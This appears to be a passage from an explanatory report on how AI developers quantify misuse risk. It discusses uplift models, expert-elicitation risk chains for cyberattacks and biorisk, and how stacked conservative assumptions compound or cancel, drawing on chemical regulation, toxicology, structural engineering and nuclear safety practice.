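The evidence is most specific for the red team. An auditor could check whether red-teamers own shares in the company, which would give them a reason not to try too hard, or whether they were paid enough to keep trying. For the uplift model, which uses their results to estimate harm, the paper cites only expert assessment. Experts can be cautious by choosing high values for most of the model's inputs, but a high estimate of the risk without AI makes the uplift look smaller.

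Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model "with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on its details. That caution applies to the worked example, where a factor-of-two error in the delay removes nearly all of the margin. They suggest conservative choices as one response to the uncertainty. Because too much conservatism leads to false alarms, they also want evaluations that are reliable without being very conservative, but they leave that problem to later work.

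The method also has limits that better parameters would not remove. It works best when an attack requires many requests over a long period. When there are many routes to harm, as in cyberattacks, no set of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks that are easiest to disguise as legitimate work, reasoning that attackers who can't get help with those won't get help with the rest. They leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few answers.

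### Chaining expert estimates

Other researchers build a risk estimate from many small expert judgements instead of red-team times. In the most developed examples, from the organisation SaferAI, the experts judge each factor in an attack separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the frequency with which attacks begin, times the chance that one runs to completion, times the harm it does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this definition to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states:

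yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The risk model further divides the chance of a successful attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step after completing the one before, and the model multiplies these chances, so small changes compound. An attack with five steps and a 50% chance at each succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often. Experts who underestimate the chance at every step by ten points would therefore underestimate the overall chance of success by a similar factor.

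For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, Murray and colleagues recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. The experts estimated each factor for AI systems of increasing ability, measured by the hardest benchmark task a system could solve. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. A simulation drew many sets of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses. Each set used only one expert's estimates, to preserve any tendency for an expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once.

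Estimates from human experts cost $10,000 and take eight weeks for a single scenario, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong post about the project. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with a language model playing five different specialists, and had one human expert review its figures.

The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce them in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent reductions partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the ranges it gave, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for attacks without AI.

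The second cause is a product of the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose an estimator gives the loss from attacks without AI a range of 1 to 60, with a best guess of 10. The average is 16.8. If the estimator keeps the same best guess for attackers with AI but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated loss drops by 40%, although nobody has said that AI makes attacks less harmful. A developer that relied on this figure would gain a safety margin from the estimator's overconfidence.

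On the scenario that both the language model and the human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula (attackers, attempts and damage) were 70% too low, the estimated loss would be too low by a factor of 37. In the study, the experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

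Human panels also disagree with each other. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared language models with the two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The panels' estimates of the chance that an attacker develops working malware differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while one language model was within 5 points of the first panel. The comparison is not fully independent, because Fritz also worked on the SaferAI cyber models.

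Lorenz and Fritz also found that an ambiguous question can shift an estimate by more than a typical safety factor. A briefing on ransomware gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. When asked about the payment, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which is too low by a factor of 3.3. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median. Lorenz and Fritz could find the error because they had a written record of the reasoning, which a single overall estimate might not have provided.

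Developers should be careful about using the top of a simulated panel's range as a cautious estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on benchmark results with known answers, the models' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Discussion among the simulated experts narrowed the spread of their estimates, but this did not show that the estimates were more accurate.

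The SaferAI models leave out safeguards and give attackers full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues say that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets such access as another factor to multiply. In the worked example, safeguards that double the attackers' time leave a third of the added harm, so they have the same effect as a one-in-three chance of full access. But a red team that measures hours would need something like the uplift model to convert them into that probability. The developer would also have to multiply only the harm that AI adds by the probability, because attackers without access can still do what they did before.

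SaferAI's researchers acknowledge in their post that the models treat the factors as independent, hold defences constant and haven't been compared with real incidents. A commenter objects that attacks would become much more common if they were very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if losses grew. The commenter would rather ask experts for the total risk directly, since they can take such reactions into account. The researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. The commenter answers that if experts agree on the details but not on the total, the chained model is hiding their disagreement. The researchers accept that they don't know whether the gain from narrow questions remains after the answers are multiplied together, and would like to try both methods on the same risk.

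Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions yet. The argument for producing them anyway is that a wrong number is usually easier to detect than a wrong rating such as "low". Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and actual losses barely change, its builders know they have to revise it.

### Asking experts for the total risk

For biological weapons, experts have much less to check their estimates against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity panels have decades of incident data, while biology panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Some researchers still divide the problem into steps. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters, from the number of capable and willing attackers to the number of deaths in an epidemic.

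The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* takes the direct approach that the commenter preferred. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities and if certain mitigations were in place.

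| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same, with mitigations | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

Based on these medians, the mitigations remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. A developer could not credit all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because the mitigations include both protection against jailbreaks and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer controls only the jailbreak protection, and its effect depends on what other developers do, since an attacker can use any available model.

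The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points looks small compared with the baseline, but it is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, which is 10,000 times the threshold that Buhl and colleagues gave as an example. Their threshold was also for an event causing 1,000 deaths, and the event here is much deadlier. The survey covers all AI models together, while a threshold might apply to only one, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Whether these mitigations leave a margin therefore depends almost entirely on whether a developer compares the remaining risk with the baseline or with a threshold.

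It would take a long time to learn from experience whether the experts are right. Even 20 years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the annual risk is the baseline 0.3% or five times higher, at 1.5%. The chance of going that long without one is 94% at the baseline and 74% at the higher risk.

The experts' forecasts of AI progress were easier to check, and progress was faster than they predicted. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. Taken at face value, the median expert's answers then imply a yearly risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%, though the experts might now consider the test a weaker sign of danger than they did when they answered.

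## How much protection do stacked conservative assumptions give?

If a developer chooses a high value for every uncertain input, the resulting risk estimate is more cautious than any single input. Risk analysts call this compounding. They have studied it mainly in chemical regulation, where it caused a long dispute, and engineers have developed ways to control it. How much protection it gives depends on the developer's goal. The developer may want only a small chance that the true risk exceeds the estimate, or an estimate well above the average of all the possible risks, and the same set of assumptions can achieve one without the other.

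### Multiplying 95th percentiles

Suppose an assessor multiplies three uncertain numbers, such as attackers per year, chance of success and damage per success. For each, the assessor uses the 95th percentile, a value the true number has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some critics of chemical regulation calculated the combined effect by multiplying the 5% chances together. For three inputs, that gives a 1 in 8,000 chance that the estimate is too low.

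Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all the inputs are too low. The estimate can also be too low because one input is far too low and the others are slightly too high. His own calculation uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve. An error by a factor of 3 is then equally likely in either direction. The calculation for k independent inputs with the same spread goes as follows:

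1. Let the logarithm of each input have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of its 95th percentile is μ + 1.645σ.
2. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the cautious estimate is kμ + 1.645kσ.
3. The variances of independent inputs add up, so the logarithm of the true risk has mean kμ and standard deviation σ√k.
4. The estimate is therefore z standard deviations above the middle of the distribution, where

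z = 1.645kσ / (σ√k) = 1.645√k

The spread σ cancels out, so the percentile is the same for narrow and wide inputs.

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | z | Percentile of the estimate | Chance that it is too low | Chance by the critics' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
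| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

Compounding is real, but much weaker than the critics claimed. The percentile also doesn't show how far the estimate is from a less cautious one. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore adds another measure, the cautious estimate divided by the 95th percentile of the total risk. If each input's 95th percentile is c times its median, this ratio is:

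F = c^(k − √k)

For three inputs, F is about 4 when c is 3 and about 18 when c is 10. Both estimates are at the 99.8th percentile, but the wider inputs inflate the result far more. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that compounding was dramatic in some and less noticeable in others.

The inputs rarely have equal spread. Bogen (1994) points out in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* that the effect of stacking conservative assumptions depends on the inputs' relative uncertainties as well as their number. Suppose one input's 95th percentile is 27 times its median, while the other two have 95th percentiles only 1.4 times theirs. The cautious estimate is then at about the 97.5th percentile, instead of the 99.8th if all three had equal spread. A developer that uses cautious values for two well-understood inputs adds little protection if a third is far more uncertain.

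### Correlated inputs and overconfident ranges

Correlation between errors also weakens the protection. Finkel gives the example of an assessor who overlooks one way in which people come into contact with a chemical, and so underestimates both the concentration and the number of people exposed. Similarly, a developer that underestimates how useful its model is to attackers may underestimate both how many will try and how many will succeed. If the logarithms of every pair of inputs have correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

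z = 1.645k / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

With three inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate falls to about the 97.8th percentile, and the chance that it is too low rises from 1 in 460 to about 1 in 46. With full correlation, it stays at the 95th percentile however many inputs the developer adds. Common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once, is an extreme case of this dependence.

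A developer that doesn't know the correlation can still calculate a minimum level of protection. If each of three inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is no more than 15%. If none of them is too low, their product isn't either, so the estimate is high enough with at least 85% probability, whatever the inputs' distributions or correlation.

This is a simple form of probability bounds analysis, which *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) suggests for finding out how much uncertainty a conservative approach covers. The guaranteed minimum falls as the number of uncertain inputs grows, to 75% for five, because each one adds another assumption that could be wrong.

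These figures also hold only if each input is at its true 95th percentile. People and language models often give ranges that are too narrow, as Lorenz and Fritz found when they tested simulated experts. If a developer's "95th percentiles" are really 80th percentiles, three independent ones put the estimate at about the 93rd percentile, which is less protection than a single correct 95th percentile would give.

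### When the average is higher than the cautious estimate

Some thresholds for AI models, such as the one Clymer and colleagues proposed, are amounts of expected harm. Expected harm is an average of the possible levels of harm, weighted by their probability, so a very large but unlikely value can account for most of it. In one of Finkel's examples, the best estimate is one death a year, with a 20% chance that the true figure is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The average is 2.62 deaths a year, more than twice the best estimate.

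For lognormal inputs, the average can even exceed the product of the 95th percentiles. The average of one input is exp(μ + σ²/2), and for k independent inputs the two quantities are:

average risk = exp(kμ + kσ²/2)

product of 95th percentiles = exp(kμ + 1.645kσ)

The average is larger when σ²/2 is more than 1.645σ, or σ is more than 3.29. At that threshold, one standard deviation is a factor of about 27, and each input's 95th percentile is about 224 times its median. The number of inputs cancels out, so a developer can't solve the problem by adding another input at its 95th percentile.

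Few inputs are that uncertain, but the limit falls quickly if the inputs are correlated. The general condition is:

σ > 3.29 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the limit is a standard deviation of 1.645, or a factor of about 5. With full correlation, the limit falls to a factor of only 3. The table shows the cautious estimate divided by the average risk for three inputs.

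| Each input's 95th percentile ÷ its median | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 53 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 44 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.4 | less than 0.0001 |

In the second row, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the percentile only from 99.8 to 97.8 but removes nearly all of the distance from the average. A developer that reported only the percentile would hide most of this loss. Inputs for AI models could plausibly be this uncertain, since the SaferAI experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's estimates.

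Using the 95th percentile of the total risk avoids compounding, but it can be less cautious than it sounds. Finkel considers three independent inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 100, by which he means about two standard deviations in either direction. On that definition, the product of the three 95th percentiles is about 30 times the average risk. But the 95th percentile of the total is only about a quarter of the average, so an assessor who used it would understate the expected harm.

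The most extreme results in the table depend on the lognormal distribution having no upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, and an attack can't kill more people than there are, so the true averages may be much lower. The developer therefore has to choose upper limits, and for very uncertain inputs that choice can affect the average more than the choice between the 90th and the 95th percentile.

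### The dispute over toxic sites

The argument about compounding was most heated over Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was contradicting its own policy. The EPA had decided that a clean-up should reduce the added cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above that goal. It then issued guidance containing so many cautious assumptions that sites had to meet a far stricter standard.

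Burmaster and Harris objected that the EPA had openly chosen a level of protection and then changed it through its method of calculation. That objection holds however cautious a regulator ought to be. An assessor could use the formula above to avoid the problem. To put the product of three equally uncertain, independent inputs at its 95th percentile, the assessor would set each input at about its 83rd percentile. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.5, each would have to be at about its 91st, so the assessor needs some idea of how the inputs are related to set them correctly.

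Finkel had answered similar critics four years earlier. He accepted that some assessments exaggerated the risk, but denied that every assumption in them was cautious. Assessors usually extrapolated in a straight line from the high doses given to animals, which could understate the risk even though many people regarded it as the most pessimistic plausible method. For vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency estimate one-ninth as large as extrapolating from low doses.

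He also argued that cautious steps sometimes make up for missing ones. Assessments at the time did not account for differences in people's susceptibility to cancer. Finkel calculated that, under one set of neutral assumptions, the official figure could be at least 50 times too low for the most susceptible 2.5% of people. If assessors made the existing steps more realistic without adding the missing one, the overall estimate could become less accurate. The same could happen in a safety case for an AI model that left out, for example, people who decide to attempt an attack only because the model exists.

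Finkel partly acknowledges a weakness in his defence. Nobody can know that a cautious step is large enough to cover an omission without estimating the size of the omission. The same conservative rule can also give much more protection in some cases than in others. One estimate might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance, and the regulator could not tell which was which. Finkel adds that conservatism can discourage research. If an agency always uses the most worrying animal test, a company has little reason to pay for another. Similarly, a developer would have a reason to run fewer evaluations if its assessor always used the worst result.

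After Burmaster and Harris, the dispute continued in a 1994 report by the US National Research Council, whose committee could not agree. Finkel's *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* argued that default assumptions should be both scientifically plausible and conservative. A response in the same report, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, favoured the fullest use of science over more conservative value judgements.

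A decade later, EPA staff were still receiving complaints from both sides, which they describe in *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, a review that began in 2003. The American Chemistry Council repeated an older charge that the agency's estimates might overstate likely risks by several orders of magnitude. Others said the agency understated risks because it looked at one chemical at a time. The staff rejected the claim that combining high values generally leads to unreasonable estimates. They explained that assessors often mix high values with typical ones so that the result falls in the upper part of the range of risks across the population. This limits compounding, but assessors can't say by how much unless they calculate the resulting percentile.

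### The toxicologist's factor of 100

Toxicologists stack cautious factors when they derive a safe dose for people from tests on animals. They usually take the highest dose that caused no observable harm and divide it by an uncertainty factor of 100. This factor multiplies 10 for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals by 10 for differences between people. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) write in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* that many assessors consider each 10 a worst case and the product more than cautious enough.

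The factor's history does not support that view. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration chose 100 arbitrarily. In 1957, an international committee listed what it should cover, including differences between species, illness in the human population and the combined effects of several additives. By the early 1980s, toxicologists had divided it into two factors of ten and no longer counted combined effects. The total stayed at 100, and European scientific committees later cited its conservatism as a reason to expect little harm from mixtures.

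The toxicologist Andrew Renwick later tried to give the factor a scientific basis, but he also started from the total of 100. He split each factor of 10 into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how sensitive its tissues are. Martin and colleagues report that his limited data could have justified a factor of 10 for absorption and removal alone in the animal-to-human step. He chose smaller values so that the product would still be 100 and the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

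Data on real chemicals show that two such factors can compound only weakly. In a 1990 analysis summarised by Martin and colleagues, Sheehan and colleagues compared mice with rats and adult mammals with newborns.

| Comparison | Share of chemicals above the factor |
|---|---|
| Mice and rats, 190 chemicals, factor of 10 | 20% |
| Adults and newborns, 238 chemicals, factor of 10 | 14% |
| Both together, factor of 100, predicted | 11.8% |
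| Both together, factor of 100, observed | 10% |

The critics' method would multiply 20% by 14% and predict that only 2.8% of chemicals exceeded the factor of 100. The true share was more than three times as high and not much below the share for either factor of 10. Neither factor of 10 was close to a 95th percentile, so multiplying them added only a little protection. The comparison is an imperfect guide to people because it substitutes differences between two kinds of rodent for differences between animals and humans.

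In other analyses, which Martin and colleagues reviewed, the share of chemicals for which a safety factor of 100 was too small ranged from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending largely on the distributions the analysts chose. Martin and colleagues considered those choices sound in only one analysis, for which they calculated a share of 15% to 20% when the safe dose comes from rat tests.

The tenfold factor for differences between people has also proved less protective than it sounds. By one estimate, it would leave 162 healthy adults per million unprotected, compared with a proposed goal of no more than 10. Some people have genetic variants that make them break down certain chemicals slowly. Protecting 99% of them could require a factor of 26 or 52, depending on which enzyme is affected.

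*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (Dourson, Ewart and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence of the factor of 10. Dourson accepts that people's sensitivity can vary by a factor of hundreds or more. But assessors start from a dose that is already safe for a relatively sensitive group, so the factor has to cover only the difference between that group and the most sensitive people, not the whole range. This argument is good where the starting group really is sensitive, but weaker when the data come from laboratory animals bred to be as alike as possible.

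Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the factor of 100 is too high or too low, because regulators have never set a binding figure for acceptable risk. AI developers have the same problem when they promise a margin without stating a threshold.

### Current guidance and limits on the total

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) still uses the factor of 100 when it has no specific data on a chemical. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, published in October, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) recommend that an international group re-examine the factor's basis and that EFSA investigate probabilistic methods. They keep the factor for now because regulators use it worldwide and changing it would need international agreement.

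The guidance separates default values, which are meant to be typical (such as a body weight of 70 kg for an adult), from uncertainty factors, which tend to be conservative. This makes it easier to see which values add caution. That is often difficult in a safety case for an AI model because developers may describe both typical and pessimistic assumptions as just "assumptions".

EFSA also has a rule for replacing default factors with measurements. The animal-to-human factor of 10 is the product of 4, for how the body handles the chemical, and 2.5, for how sensitive its tissues are. If measurements showed no difference in how rats and people handle a chemical, an assessor would replace the 4 with 1, and the total factor would fall from 100 to 25. If they showed a large difference, the total would rise. An AI developer could likewise replace an assumed allowance for the elicitation gap with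 a measured one, instead of keeping both.

Assessors can add further factors when the evidence is poor. Bennekou and colleagues recommend a factor of 2 if the animal study was shorter than ideal. If even the lowest dose in the study did harm, they recommend a factor equal to the ratio between the doses, which might be 4. Multiplied by the 100, these two factors give 800. They advise assessors to try to get better data before adding factors.

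Some regulators limit the total factor. In 2002, an EPA technical panel recommended a maximum of 3,000 and advised against setting a safe dose at all if four or more kinds of extrapolation each needed a full factor of 10. By this reasoning, a very large stack suggests that assessors know too little to give a number. An AI developer that needed several tenfold allowances to reach a conclusion might likewise do better to delay the claim and run more tests.

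### Partial factors in structural codes

Structural engineers face the same problem when both the load on a building and the strength of its materials are uncertain. Older codes used one overall safety factor, while modern codes use partial factors, which increase each load and reduce each strength separately. Code writers choose these factors together so that the structure reaches a target reliability.

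The European code for ordinary buildings aims for a reliability index, β, of 3.8 over 50 years. This means that the expected safety margin is 3.8 standard deviations away from failure, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. If the logarithms of strength and load have standard deviations σ_R and σ_S, the median strength has to exceed the median load by a factor of:

exp(β × √(σ_R² + σ_S²))

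Suppose σ_R is 0.15 and σ_S is 0.25. The required factor is 3.0, which the engineer can divide into 2.3 for the load and 1.3 for the strength, with the larger share going to the load because it is more uncertain. An engineer who instead assumed a load 3.8 standard deviations too high and a strength 3.8 standard deviations too low would need a factor of 4.6, making the building about 50% stronger than the target requires.

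The factors printed in the codes are smaller, often around 1.5, because engineers apply them to values that are already cautious, such as a strength that 95% of concrete samples exceed. The printed factors are therefore only part of the total margin. Similarly, the buffer in an AI developer's framework may not include the caution already in its inputs.

### Worst-case and root-sum-square tolerances

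Manufacturers have to decide how far small errors in separate parts could add up. Suppose a machine has ten parts in a row, each of which may be up to 0.1 mm too long or too short. An engineer doing a worst-case calculation adds the limits and allows for a total error of 1 mm. In a root-sum-square calculation, the engineer squares the limits, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 0.32 mm. The smaller figure is reasonable if the errors are independent, because some parts will be too long and others too short.

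The same two methods apply to factors that multiply, once an assessor takes logarithms. If three inputs each have a 95th percentile 3 times their median, the worst-case method multiplies the three ratios to get 27. The root-sum-square method gives 6.7, which is the ratio of the product's 95th percentile to its median if the inputs are independent lognormals. Dividing 27 by 6.7 gives the factor of 4 from Cullen's measure.

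If the same badly adjusted tool cuts all ten parts, they may all be too long, and the root-sum-square figure will be too small. A correlation of 0.5 among the three multiplied inputs would raise the correct total from 6.7 to 14.7, and full correlation would raise it to 27. Engineers can measure parts to check whether their errors are related. An AI developer that chooses the smaller total has to show that its inputs are independent, which is hard when the same experts estimated all of them.

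### Best estimate plus uncertainty

Nuclear engineers originally put caution into the model of an accident itself. US rules from the 1970s on the loss of a reactor's coolant required analysts to assume, for example, that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard of the time predicted. Since 1988, the rules have also allowed best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis. The analyst uses the most realistic model available and adds the caution at the end:

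1. Give each uncertain input a range of values and a probability for each part of the range.
2. Draw one value for every input at random and run the model.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare a high percentile of the results with the safety limit.

As few as 59 independent runs can give a cautious estimate of the 95th percentile of the results, regardless of how many inputs the model has. The chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the highest of them is at or above it with 95% confidence.

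The British nuclear guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* says that design basis analysis, a standard method for safety cases, must be conservative. But it also says that excessive conservatism is relatively common. Typical signs are a safety case that is larger, more complex and more expensive than expected, or one that finds many shortfalls where a comparable plant has few or none.

A risk estimate from a realistic model can still be too low if the analyst leaves out the uncertainty. Finkel describes how the EPA reduced its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8 in 1987. The new model had 46 biological inputs, and the agency used a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists later ran the model 1,000 times with plausible ranges for the inputs and found a more than 5% chance that the potency was higher than the EPA's original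 estimate, which the agency had abandoned as too cautious.

### What AI developers would need

Each of these methods can give a smaller and better-justified margin than plain multiplication, but only with evidence that AI developers mostly lack.

| Method | Evidence it needs | What AI developers have |
|---|---|---|
| Partial factors | records of loads, tests of materials to destruction, a target failure rate | red-team attacks that defeat the safeguards, little data on real attackers, no shared target |
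| Worst-case tolerances | limits that inspectors enforce | limits on their own services, but no known upper limit on attackers' skill |
| Root-sum-square tolerances | measurements showing how errors vary and that they are independent | repeated test runs, but few independent estimates of the main inputs |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | a model that experiments have confirmed | risk models and expert ranges, but no validated link from test results to harm |

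AI developers come closest to structural engineers in testing to destruction, as when red teams break safeguards. But an engineer can compare the strength of a beam directly with records of wind, snow and traffic. A developer that knows how many hours a safeguard lasts still has to estimate how many hours real attackers would spend on it. Records of blocked requests and banned accounts could help, but they leave out attackers the developer failed to notice. Engineers can also test many samples of the same steel, whereas a developer may change both the model and its safeguards within months.

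AI developers could already calculate a best estimate with uncertainty, since Murray and colleagues' simulations of cyberattacks work in much the same way. Nuclear engineers, though, have checked their models against experiments, including deliberate losses of coolant in a small test reactor. Until someone compares the cyberattack models with real incidents, the simulations' random draws show how uncertain the inputs are but not whether the models are right.

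## When do conservative assumptions cancel or fail together?

Whether an assumption is conservative depends on which quantity the developer compares with its threshold. For example, a high estimate of how often attackers succeed without AI is conservative for total risk, because it raises the estimate of that risk. But it makes the model look less harmful when the developer measures uplift, which is the risk with the model minus the risk without it.

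### Caution about the baseline

In the worked example for the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, each month of effort raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points without AI and by 0.4 with the safeguarded model. The resulting uplift is 0.054, below the threshold of 0.1. The table shows the effect of doubling one or more of the inputs as a precaution.

| Input doubled | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
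|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 2 |
| Attempts per year | 0.108 | 2 |
| Success rate without AI | 0 | 1 |
| Success rate with the safeguarded model | 0.162 | 4 |
| Both success rates | 0.108 | 2 |

Doubling the success rate without AI to 0.4% a month removes the uplift. Doubling the number of attempts pushes the difference above the threshold but leaves the ratio at 2, because the number of attempts cancels out. High estimates of the number of attackers or the damage they do therefore add no safety margin when a developer's limit is a ratio, as in Anthropic's planning trial.

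The last row matters because experts often judge the effect of AI as a multiple of the baseline. If they say the model doubles an attacker's chance of success, a higher baseline increases the difference between the success rates with and without the model, so a high baseline is cautious. If they estimated the two rates separately, a high baseline is incautious because it shrinks that difference. A safety case that calls its baseline "conservative" should explain which method the experts used.

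An out-of-date baseline can understate uplift, just as a deliberately high one can. Clymer and colleagues note that measures outside the developer's control, such as hardening critical infrastructure, can lower attackers' chances of success with or without AI. Suppose such a measure cuts the monthly success rate from 0.2% to 0.1% without AI, but only from 0.4% to 0.35% with the model. Total risk falls from 0.108 to 0.0945 units, but the uplift rises from 0.054 to 0.0675 because the model now accounts for more of the remaining risk. A developer that kept the old baseline would report an uplift of only 0.0405.

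No single baseline is cautious for both total risk and uplift. A developer that needs to report both can calculate total risk with a baseline from the top of the experts' range and uplift with one from the bottom.

### Caution about attackers' skill

Assuming that attackers are skilled also seems cautious, because skilled attackers are more likely to succeed. However, they may gain relatively less from a model.

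| Attackers | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| Skilled | 40% | 48% | 1.2 | 8 points |

A developer that limited the ratio to 2.8 would reject this model on the figures for novices and accept it on the figures for skilled attackers. Limiting the difference to 5 percentage points instead would reverse both decisions. The number of attackers matters too. If 1,000 novices and 50 skilled people each make one attempt, the model adds 40 successes among the novices and four among the skilled, so a developer that considered only skilled attackers would miss most of the harm.

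A developer might describe choosing skilled red teamers and choosing skilled participants for an uplift trial as "using experts", but the two choices can have opposite effects on the safety margin. Skilled red teamers get past safeguards sooner, which shortens the measured delay and adds to the margin. Skilled trial participants raise the control group's score, which lowers the highest ratio a model can reach. If the control group in Anthropic's planning trial had averaged 40% instead of 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 2.5, so no model could have failed the test by reaching the limit of 2.8.

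### How caution can hide the largest risk

Nuclear analysts have found a similar reversal within a single risk assessment. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) considers a plant whose protective barriers work independently. An accident requires all of them to fail, so its probability is the product of their failure probabilities. Taking one barrier out of service for maintenance divides that product by the barrier's failure probability, so assuming a higher failure probability makes the barrier appear to matter less.

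His example has two barriers.

| | Conservative estimate | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each barrier fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that both fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure with one barrier out of service | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase during maintenance | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of yearly risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |

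The conservative estimate is higher in every state of the plant, so it overstates the total risk. But a manager who relied on it would see little reason to shorten the 12-hour maintenance period, even though more than half of the year's risk arises then.

The same thing can happen when an AI developer exempts some users from its classifiers. Suppose that exempt users send 1% of all harmful requests, and that the classifiers let through 1% of the rest. About half of the answered harmful requests then come from exempt users. If the developer cautiously assumes that the classifiers let through 10%, exempt users appear to account for only 9%. Perfecting the classifiers then looks 11 times as useful as ending the exemptions, although the two would help equally. Real developers vet the users they exempt, so the true share may be much smaller, but the cautious assumption would still understate it.

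The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects risk assessments to be realistic and leaves decision-makers to add caution. Its advisory committee warned in 1991 that if analysts and decision-makers both add caution, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered." In practice, analysts often start with conservative assumptions for every scenario and refine only the scenarios that look important. The NRC accepts this as efficient but advises care when someone later uses the model for another purpose, such as asking what happens if a particular component has already failed. El-Shanawany's maintenance example shows why this care is needed.

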